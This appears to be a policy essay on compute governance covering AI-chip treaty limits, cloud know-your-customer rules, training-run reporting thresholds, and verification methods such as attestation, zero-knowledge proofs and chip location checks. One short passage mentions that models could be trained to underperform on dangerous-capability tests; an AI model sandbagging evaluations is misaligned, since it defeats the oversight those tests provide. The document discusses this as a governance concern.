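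The treaty also restricts AI research, partly to keep the 16-chip limit from falling so low that inspectors would eventually need to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, the limit would have to drop below one chip within three years. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible.

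The treaty's proponents acknowledge that a government could abuse powers to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers, but they reply that the current race is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a serious point, but it compares the treaty with almost no controls, whereas the necessity test requires a comparison with the next less intrusive scheme. The draft also has a problem with legal clarity. If its chief administrator saw a security risk, they could immediately change the compute limits and the boundaries of forbidden research for up to thirty days, so a researcher's work could become illegal overnight.

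### The case against compute monitoring

Many opponents of monitoring fear those who would do it more than they fear AI models. Sastry and colleagues cite two critics, Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, who worry that visibility into computing would threaten civil liberties and that central control of it would concentrate power. They also cite Thierer on the economic cost, since digital technology has grown quickly partly because people did not need permission to use computers. A high threshold for monitoring only postpones this objection if more of the industry crosses it every year. Providers would also face a conflict with privacy rules, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation complains about.

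The Principles take the strictest civil-liberties position, saying governments should never make service providers collect data purely for state surveillance, make hardware vendors build in monitoring, or make users identify themselves as a condition of service. Applied literally to compute, they would prohibit both know-your-customer rules and continuous telemetry. But the Principles are concerned with people's communications, and a company renting 100,000 chips has a weaker claim to anonymity than someone sending an email. The Global Network Initiative, which takes a milder view, accepts that national security can justify controls on AI hardware. But it urges governments not to make companies track users or proactively monitor their activity, and warns that chip tracking could create security weaknesses.

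Other critics, including the AI researcher Sara Hooker, a prominent sceptic of compute thresholds, doubt that compute is a good measure of danger. If compute predicts danger poorly, requiring reports on large training runs will burden harmless projects and miss dangerous ones, so the scheme will fail the suitability step before anyone considers privacy. AlphaFold 2 and the $200 attack on Llama 2 support this objection. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A regulator could therefore use compute to decide which models to examine, then test those models to judge the danger.

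### How much depends on the size of the risk

Even a modest belief in catastrophic risk is enough to justify requiring reports on large runs. A few companies would send the regulator figures they already have, so even a small chance of early warning could justify the burden if the regulator kept the figures secure. Someone who still opposes the reports must think that the danger is negligible, that compute is useless for detecting it, or that the government would leak or abuse the records. The last objection is the strongest, but how strong it is depends on the government.

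Justifying the treaty requires much stronger beliefs. Its 10% figure rests on expert opinion, and experts disagree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the rest gave a lower chance. Even those who accept the 10% figure also need reason to think that the treaty would prevent the disaster and that a less intrusive scheme would not.

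The balance depends on how much extra safety the extra intrusion provides. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 10%, that large-run reports would reduce it to 8%, and that near-complete monitoring would reduce it to 3%. In a world of eight billion people, near-complete monitoring would then save an expected 400 million more lives than large-run reports. If all three risks were a hundred times smaller, it would still save an expected four million more.

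Figures like these could justify almost any loss of privacy, including a camera in every home, which is a good reason not to settle the question by multiplication alone. Human rights law guards against this reasoning in two ways. The government must show that the intrusion is necessary to achieve the benefit, and, as OHCHR explains, no restriction may leave the right to privacy meaningless, however important the aim. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's numerical limits as best guesses and say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. They propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures, which supporters of narrow monitoring could also accept.

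## Writing a reporting rule that collects as little as possible

Reports on large training runs are one transparency measure that both camps could accept, but a carelessly written rule can require data on many people who will never train a large model. Drafters must decide who reports, what triggers a report, which fields it contains, how long anyone keeps the data and who is exempt. The US Commerce Department faced all these choices when it proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024. The rule seems never to have taken effect, but it is a useful example because the department made several choices that weakened privacy, sometimes for understandable reasons.

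### The Commerce Department's identity checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes two rules with different targets. Hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify the attackers. President Trump's executive order of January 2021 therefore told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added reports on foreigners who train large AI models. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so the identity checks would have applied regardless of how much computing a customer used. They would have covered free trials, AI chips and services such as proxies, which relay internet traffic.

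Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also have had to record the IP address, date and time of each login. A company opening an account would have had to name anyone who substantially controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, and those people would have gone through the same checks. The department left out national identity numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary.

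The draft exempted Americans from verification, but a provider can't tell who is American without asking everyone. The department asked for comments on whether providers should delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, but the draft didn't require it. An exemption based on how much compute a customer rents would avoid the problem. The draft had no such exemption, so an American cloud company would have had to keep a file on the student training a model on censored posts, even if the student rented only a few GPUs.

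The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effect on users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation shared the department's aim but called the proposed solutions ineffective. Some people had already told the department in 2021 that skilled hackers would get around identity checks.

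### A trigger that depends on what a model can do

The AI part of the proposal gave providers 15 days to report any deal with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Examples of these capabilities included finding software vulnerabilities and generating disinformation, which almost any good chatbot can do. The department planned to publish the technical conditions later and said they might include a compute threshold. As Lu objected, providers would have had no agreed test for what to report until then.

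The proposal's definition of "knowledge" made this vagueness worse. A provider would count as knowing about a reportable deal if it was aware of a high probability of one, and officials could infer that awareness from its "willful avoidance of facts". A provider that respected its customers' privacy might therefore worry about appearing to avoid facts deliberately. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, and a wilful violation could lead to up to 20 years in prison. A cautious provider would either inspect its customers' work or report every large foreign customer. A published compute threshold would have given it no reason to inspect customers' work.

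Each report would have contained the customer's identity details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected its model weights, and any breaches in the previous four years. A thief who obtained these reports could use them to find the developers with the weakest security. The department could then have asked for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, again with 15 days to reply. Limiting the fields in a report does little to protect customers if officials can ask for more whenever they like.

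### What followed the revocation

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the legal basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on his own 2021 order. Even so, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists no further step on the proposed rule after the consultation closed in April 2024. AGORA, a Georgetown University database, describes the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

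The government has since used export controls to screen remote customers. A January 2026 rule on selling AI chips to China and Macau requires exporters to confirm that no prohibited party will get remote access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Pillsbury, another law firm, says the rule also requires identifying cloud customers who access the chips from places such as China, Russia and Iran. In November the administration announced an identification rule for overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, as reported in V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. These rules depend much more on where customers are than on how much compute they use.

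Congress has considered broader powers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. Gear Live explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security has traditionally regulated goods in transit, and a remote login is not a shipment, so the bill would give it explicit authority over remote access. Customers' privacy would then depend on the rules the bureau wrote. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Suspicion is an even looser trigger than capabilities, though under a voluntary scheme providers at least face no penalty for failing to look for misuse. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad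 Smith, planned to renew his call in December for a duty on providers to screen customers developing AI and report questionable behaviour.

States can also legislate. A 2024 California bill, which Lu describes, would have required testing and due diligence for models above a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

### Checking only the largest customers

A few months before the Commerce proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested a much narrower scheme. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations, without needing to see any code or data. It would check the identity only of customers approaching a threshold, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached 100% without passing the checks. Egan and Heim suggested setting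 the initial threshold at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than that or far more.

Customers who reached the threshold would have to give more information than under the Commerce proposal. Egan and Heim's list of possible fields includes a company's directors, board members and tax number. For key staff and owners, it includes date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number, which the Commerce Department had decided it didn't need. A company spending $50 million has probably given most of this to its bank. But a list of the home addresses of people who run frontier AI companies would be valuable to spies, and a regulator doesn't need one to find out who is training large models.

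Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would tell the government only about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Some parts of the suggested profile are easy to check, such as whether a company is on a US sanctions list. Others need judgment, and two providers could judge the same customer differently. For example, they would have to decide whether a company has "strong links" to a country of concern, which might include a director's post at a research institution there.

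Heim and colleagues also treat keeping records and reporting them to the authorities as separate duties. They define record keeping as the selective collection of high-level information, such as how much compute a customer used. They would extend it to American customers at frontier scale, which removes the need to sort customers by nationality. They would also cover AI companies that use their own data centres, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by owning its chips. The records could be used, they suggest, to trace models after an incident and to study AI's environmental impact. The second use would require energy data that a safety regulator may not need, so the rule should state its purpose before it lists the data it requires.

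### The threshold arithmetic

A provider can convert a threshold into chip-hours with one formula:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. (The earlier figure of 94 million assumed 30% of peak speed.) To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips.

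Ordinary customers use far less compute than the threshold. The start-up that normally rents 500 chips uses about 4.4 million chip-hours a year, so it would take 16 years to reach the threshold. Even its secret booking of 20,000 chips for 90 days in the spring would use only 43 million chip-hours, or 62% of the threshold. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would get the 50% warning and might start its checks.

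Each tenfold cut in the threshold brings in customers a tenth of the size.

| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 100 days | Time for the 500-chip start-up to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70 million | 29,000 | 16 years |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 2,900 | 19 months |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 290 | 2 months |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 29 | 6 days |
| 10^22 | 7,000 | 3 | 14 hours |

A university laboratory could reach the threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's order set for biological models. Cloud companies would have trouble applying this threshold, because they can't tell biological data from any other kind without looking at it. The duty to report should fall on the developer, who knows what the data is.

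A chip-hour threshold also has to specify how to convert operations into chip-hours, because providers' bills don't show how efficiently a customer used the chips. If the rule assumed that every H100 ran at its peak speed, the threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 28 million chip-hours, and the start-up's spring booking would exceed it. Assuming 40% of peak speed would catch fewer customers by mistake, but it would miss an unusually efficient developer. Either assumption is better for privacy than requiring detailed telemetry to measure each customer's efficiency.

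The rule also needs to limit the period over which it counts compute. If the count never reset, the start-up would have to report after 16 years simply because it had stayed in business. Even a 12-month count would include failed experiments and time spent answering users' requests. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training run itself. When a customer's total exceeds the threshold, the provider should therefore ask whether any single run exceeded it before reporting anything.

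Egan and Heim, like Sastry and colleagues, want regular reviews of the threshold. A review might even lead to a higher threshold if society gets better at managing the risks.

### Facts, judgments and rounded figures

Lu sees constitutional advantages in objective fields, such as processing power and training time. These fields are also practical, because the provider can fill them in from its invoices and the customer can check them and correct mistakes. A statement of purpose is much less reliable, and Egan and Heim concede that providers would find it hard to verify. Dishonest customers would make one up, so the requirement would reveal only the plans of honest customers.

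Objective figures can still reveal too much if they are exact. Suppose a company reports that a run used 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s between 1 March and 9 June. A rival who obtained the report could work out that the company had used roughly 58,000 chips, and estimate the budget from rental prices. If the company reported only that the run used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations and took one to six months, the number of H100s could be anywhere from 16,000 to almost a million.

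Most of the fields in the Commerce proposal have a less revealing version, but each substitution takes something away from the regulator.

| Field in the 2024 proposal | Less revealing version | What the regulator would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated operations | A range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 | A way to notice that a developer's runs had tripled in size |
| Start and end dates | The half-year in which the run starts | The chance to intervene before a particular run ends |
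| Type of chip | Nothing | A way to check the operations against the hours billed |
| Login addresses and times | The country where the company is registered | Evidence that a front company's staff work elsewhere |
| Security policies and past breaches | Whether an independent auditor approved the security (yes or no) | Details of weaknesses that several developers share |

A yes-or-no answer to "Did any run exceed 10^26 operations?" would disclose less than a range. That is enough for a regulator that only needs to know which developers to contact, but not for one that has to decide which to contact first. A sensible compromise is to report ranges routinely, keep the exact figures in the provider's records, and release them only for a specific case with independent approval. Who should hold those records and whether a cryptographic proof could replace the report are separate questions.

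### Deleting records and exempting providers

The Commerce proposal set a minimum time for providers to keep identity records but no deadline for deleting them. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, because the department wanted police to be able to investigate suspicious accounts. If a customer stayed ten years, the provider would have had to keep the first login record for twelve. The retention clause applied only to providers' records, not to the department's own copies of AI reports.

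A more careful rule would limit how long each field can be kept. For example, a provider might delete login records after 90 days and exact compute figures two years after the run. The department would delete its reports on a similar schedule unless it had opened an investigation.

Providers could have avoided the identity checks, though not the AI reports, by running an approved programme to detect abuse. The department would have considered whether a provider volunteered forensic information to law enforcement and joined other companies in privacy-preserving data sharing. Many customers would have been worse off under such a programme, because it would have spared them some paperwork but required the provider to watch their accounts for suspicious activity.

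### What the regulator gives up

A rule limited to runs above 10^26 operations would not help catch hackers who rent a single server. Catching them was the original purpose of the identity checks, and it may justify a separate rule. But the department should have to show that the separate rule is necessary for that purpose, without relying on the dangers of frontier AI.

Developers could also stay below the threshold by splitting a job between providers, much as bank customers split deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. If two providers each supplied 6 × 10^25 operations, neither would report anything, although the total would be above 10^26. Splitting is less attractive to developers because they prefer to train on one large cluster with fast connections. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only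 the names that appear on both lists. Competition law may restrict such cooperation, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance.

Some training would move abroad. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks, but they advised the department to delay the AI reports until allies had agreed to similar rules. A narrow rule might drive away fewer customers, but the regulator would get no information from it about those who leave.

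Regulators who receive only ranges would also have less evidence for setting the next threshold, because they couldn't easily tell whether developers were getting better results from the same compute. Industry-wide totals would help, but with only a handful of companies above the threshold, each could subtract its own figure and make a good guess at its rivals'. Early deletion could also hinder investigations. If a stolen model were used in a cyberattack a year after training, investigators could still learn which company had rented the chips, but the logins that might identify the thief would be gone.

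## Proving compliance without showing the workload

A regulator that accepts a range or a yes-or-no answer still has to decide whether to believe it. Reading the developer's code and data would settle the question but also expose everything the report left out. The three alternatives are for the chip to sign a statement about the software it is running, for the developer to supply a mathematical proof about the training, or for a protected computer to repeat a random sample of the work. For example, if a developer claims to have trained a model on a declared dataset with fewer than 10^26 operations, the regulator wants to check both parts of the claim without seeing the dataset or the model's weights.

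### A signed statement from the chip

Confidential computing keeps the operator out by encrypting data whenever it leaves the processor or GPU. An operator who copies the server's memory or taps a cable gets only scrambled data. Customers can't see this happening, so they need evidence from the chip, which attestation provides in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
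2. When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the "measurement".
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together.
5. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches approved software, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check stops anyone from reusing an old statement.

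These checks show that genuine hardware started the approved software, but not that the software makes good decisions (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*).

An ordinary GPU attestation reveals little about the job. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, it includes the versions of the GPU's driver and firmware and whether the GPU's measurements match the reference values. To support the developer's claim, the protected environment would also have to run a program that counts operations, compares the dataset's hash with the declared one and signs the results. Someone both sides trust would need to read that program beforehand, because a measurement identifies the program without showing that it counts correctly.

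*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for safety tests. The developer sends an encrypted model and the auditor an encrypted test to a protected environment, so neither sees the other's files. The environment runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. Running a small Llama model on the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The prototype cost more mostly because its protected environment couldn't use a GPU.

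Newer protected environments include GPUs, but training on them was slow in early tests. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average as on unprotected ones. GPT-2-XL, an old language model, took 41.6 times as long, because the GPUs had to encrypt and authenticate every message they exchanged. Sending fewer, larger messages cut that to about three times as long.

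Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured much smaller slowdowns on a machine with eight Nvidia B200s. Training took 11% and 13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third, while well-tuned inference was 1% to 3% slower. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. They tested only one machine, whereas frontier training links thousands. They also note that protected mode blocks the usual fast route for data between machines. If a 12% slowdown held at that scale, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 8 million extra chip-hours.

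Attestation can also disclose more than the regulator needs. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) warn in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an unfinished proposal for internet engineers, that the signed evidence may include serial numbers, or a combination of software versions distinctive enough to identify one machine. A list of versions also shows an attacker which known flaws to try. Their solution builds on a specification from the IETF, a body that sets internet standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* separates the verifier, who examines the evidence, from the "relying party", who acts on the result. For example, an independent laboratory could examine the versions and serial numbers and tell the regulator only that the software was approved.

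The laboratory would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia, for instance, installs a signing key in its switch trays before customers receive them. Intel offers a service that can check Nvidia GPUs locally, but it depends on Nvidia for reference measurements and certificate status. A government that distrusts Nvidia, or the country where Nvidia is based, gains little from a second company's check. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which result to trust. But a single broken environment could then leak the model.

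Attestation is least reliable when a developer uses it to prove its own compliance, because the developer may own the machine and benefit from breaking its protection. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weaken protected environments when the operator holds the machine. A developer who extracted a signing key could sign false statements that would pass every check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that checks how the first is used. The keys would be erased if anyone tampered with the enclosure. Without such enclosures, a regulator that relies on attestation from a developer's own data centre also needs guards, seals or inspections.

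### A mathematical proof of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the regulator no longer has to trust the chip. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and starting weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint that resembles a hash, but the developer can later prove facts about the contents without revealing them. The developer then trains the model, saves the intermediate values, and uses them to compute a proof that each step followed the declared procedure. The regulator checks the proof against the commitments and learns only that this claim is true.

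Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and each number in the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding up the terms. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial, and the verifier checks that it agrees with the prover's previous claim and replies with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 (2^12) terms takes 12 rounds. After the last round, the verifier needs to check only one point against the commitments.

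A false sum passes only if the random numbers happen to hide the error. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, give the maximum probability as

m × d ÷ |F|

where m is the number of rounds, d is the highest degree of the polynomials, and |F| is the number of values in the number system, about 2^254. With 12 rounds and polynomials of degree 2, the probability is about one in 10^75. Functions such as exponentials are harder to write as sums of products, so the prover shows instead that each input and output it used appears in a public table of valid pairs.

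Proving is much slower than training. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain that AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the job fits on one GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

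Early systems handled only small models. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving a training step for a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive steps so that the final proof doesn't grow with the length of the run. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each step for an image-recognition network that also had 10 million parameters, and a later version took about 15 minutes.

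Researchers have since moved to models over a thousand times larger by proving fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. Liao and colleagues' zkLoRA proves fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. VFT, presented in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), also proves this kind of fine-tuning.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving a model's test performance instead of its training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them. This can't show which data the developer used or how long the training took, but it may be enough for a regulator that cares only about the finished model.

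| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Full training, step by step | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 2 to 4 seconds |
| VFT (2025) | A whole fine-tuning run | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB | 0.2 seconds |
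| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's test result | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 2 to 3 minutes for commitments | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 seconds |

Liang and colleagues calculated their proving times by adding up benchmarks of the model's parts, so a complete proof might take longer.

These systems are still far from proving a frontier training run. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step with zkLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 10^26 operations takes 29,000 chips 100 days. At the same ratio, proving that run in another 100 days would take 29 million chips, nearly 20 times the capacity of Colossus 2. The ratio for full training could be higher or lower, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving inference because training takes longer, often involves randomness,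 and has steps that depend on earlier ones. Current systems also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format before producing a proof, so the proof may not match the original computation exactly.

Even with a zero-knowledge proof, the answer to an auditor's question can reveal private information. Liang and colleagues' method lets an auditor measure how well a model predicts a text the auditor chooses, and an unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. An auditor who had a patient's medical record could use this to guess whether a hospital had trained its model on that record. A rule should therefore limit which questions an auditor may ask, and how many. The method also assumes that the auditor knows the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

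### Repeating a random sample

A regulator doesn't have to check every training step if cheating would affect many of them. During training, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the training state, including the weights) and logs the data and settings for each step. It sends hashes of these records to the regulator, which then chooses steps at random. If the developer knew the sample before sending the hashes, it could make those steps genuine and falsify the rest. The developer loads the records for the chosen steps into a protected environment, which checks the hashes, repeats the steps, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. The regulator receives only a signed statement of whether they matched.

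If a fraction f of the steps is false, the probability that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a run's steps are false and a verifier checks 300 steps at random, the probability of finding at least one false step is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The length of the run hardly matters, as long as it has many more than 300 steps.

| Share of steps that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
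|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who used the wrong dataset throughout, but it often misses one who added a little forbidden data. If 100 of a run's 100,000 steps used forbidden data, 300 checks would miss all of them about three times in four.

The verifier should always check the beginning and end of the run. A developer could start from a model it had secretly trained elsewhere. Every logged step would then be genuine, but the log would leave out most of the compute. To prevent this, the verifier can check that the starting weights came from a declared random seed and that the final checkpoint matches the model the developer released.

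Repeating 300 of 100,000 training steps adds only 0.3% to the compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is about 210,000 chip-hours, or a month on 290 chips if the model fits on them. Storage may be a bigger problem. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, so saving them after every step would require 200,000 terabytes. Saving every hundredth step would cut this to 2,000 terabytes, but the verifier would have to repeat 100 steps to get from one checkpoint to the next. Checking 300 of these stretches would mean repeating 30% of the run.

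An honest developer might also fail the check, because chips can round the same calculation differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a way to control these differences. In one comparison, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. The method requires a trusted auditor, who may learn about the training data, so adding a protected environment would help. A verifier could instead ignore small mismatches, but that would let dishonest developers cheat slightly.

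Developers might also design code or data specifically to pass a partial re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such code or data as an open problem. It also proposes small clusters that both sides can physically secure, which would make it much harder for the developer to attack the machines doing the checks.

Sampling could also reduce the time needed for zero-knowledge proofs. Liao and colleagues mention VeriML, an earlier system that proves randomly chosen steps, though only for simple models. At zkLoRA's slowest speed, proving 300 fine-tuning steps would take about 21 hours, compared with 29 days for 10,000, not counting the time to make the commitments.

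### Choosing a method

| Method | What it may leak | Extra computing | What the regulator must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's identity and software versions | 11% to 24% more time in eight-GPU tests | The chip maker, the approved software and the machine's physical security | Available, but weak against a hostile owner |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whatever the answer implies, and sometimes the architecture | About 1,000 times the original step for fine-tuning | The cryptography and the proof software | Prototypes |
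| Sampled re-running | The sampled data and weights, if the protected environment fails | 0.3% for 300 of 100,000 steps, plus storage | The protected environment and the random choice of steps | Parts exist, but developers may be able to fool it |

A hospital that wants to hide patients' scans from its cloud company can already use confidential computing. The cloud company could still attack its own machines, but it has less to gain than a developer hiding a forbidden training run. For very large runs, rerunning a sample of the computation on a small, guarded cluster looks most promising, because securing 290 chips is much easier than securing 29,000. Zero-knowledge proofs suit narrow claims about a finished model or a short fine-tuning job better, especially when the two sides can't agree on hardware to trust.

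### Undeclared chips and undefined safety

All three methods check only what the developer has declared. Suppose a company owns 60,000 chips and provides a perfect proof about a run on 29,000 of them. The regulator learns nothing about the other 31,000, which the company could be using to answer users' questions or train a second model.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. In known data centres, inspectors could use power sensors or network taps to check that declared jobs account for all the chips' activity. Finding hidden data centres may require whistleblowers or intelligence agencies. The regulator would need some information about every large cluster, including those of companies that never train large models, which would bring back some of the intrusion that private proofs avoid.

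A proof also requires a statement precise enough for a computer to check, such as "fewer than 10^26 operations". The word "safe" is too imprecise, but a regulator could instead require a model to refuse 99% of a set of dangerous requests, and an attested test or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm the score. The model might still help with dangerous requests outside the set. Petrie and colleagues add that developers could train models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

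Baker and colleagues say it takes a separate analysis to decide whether a technical rule achieves its policy aim. Liang and colleagues likewise warn against treating their certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

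## Checking where chips are

A proof about declared work can't help a regulator find a smuggled chip. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers buy them through shell companies and resellers elsewhere. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Congress is now close to requiring checks on where exported chips are. The most discussed method reveals a chip's rough region rather than its address, but the records that go with it can reveal much more.

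### Statements, audits and tags

The least intrusive option is to ask companies where their chips are. An owner would report serial numbers and addresses, which an honest company keeps anyway, and the regulator would compare them with sales records. The weakness is that smugglers would file false reports. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes their usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company imports GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

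An on-site audit is harder to cheat. An inspector visits the data centre and looks for chips with particular serial numbers. A random sample is enough, as it is for checking training steps. If 5% of the chips were missing, a sample of 59 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. Audits should come at random or at very short notice, so that the owner doesn't have time to borrow chips or move them back before the visit. A visit also reveals things unrelated to smuggling, such as the building's layout and how much space is unused.

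Tamper-evident tags make audits more reliable because they show visible damage if someone removes them, so an inspector can tell whether a serial number still belongs to the machine it is attached to. A plain seal reveals nothing between inspections, but a tag with a transmitter is a tracking device. US authorities have hidden trackers in chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the chips. Satellite positioning wouldn't solve this, because GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

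### Timing the reply

The remaining option is to send a signal to the chip and time the answer. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification, and it has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it does for attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
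4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance and compares it with where the chip should be.

Nobody can prepare an answer in advance, because the number is new each time. The conversion in the last step is simple:

maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. It is probably a good deal closer, because cables rarely run straight, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't easily make it look nearer.

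| Reply time | Maximum distance from the server | Area the chip could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 3.1 million km², nearly the size of India |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 785,000 km², about the size of Turkey |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 31,000 km², about the size of Belgium |
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 2,800 km², slightly more than Luxembourg |

It is often enough to place a chip within a large circle. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and slightly further from the mainland, so if a server there got a reply from a chip in under 19 milliseconds, the chip couldn't be in either. A 10-millisecond reply wouldn't show whether the chip was in Malaysia, Singapore or southern Thailand, but it would be enough for an official who only wanted to know that it wasn't in China. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so the reply would have to arrive within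 1.4 milliseconds, and the server would have to be in or near the city.

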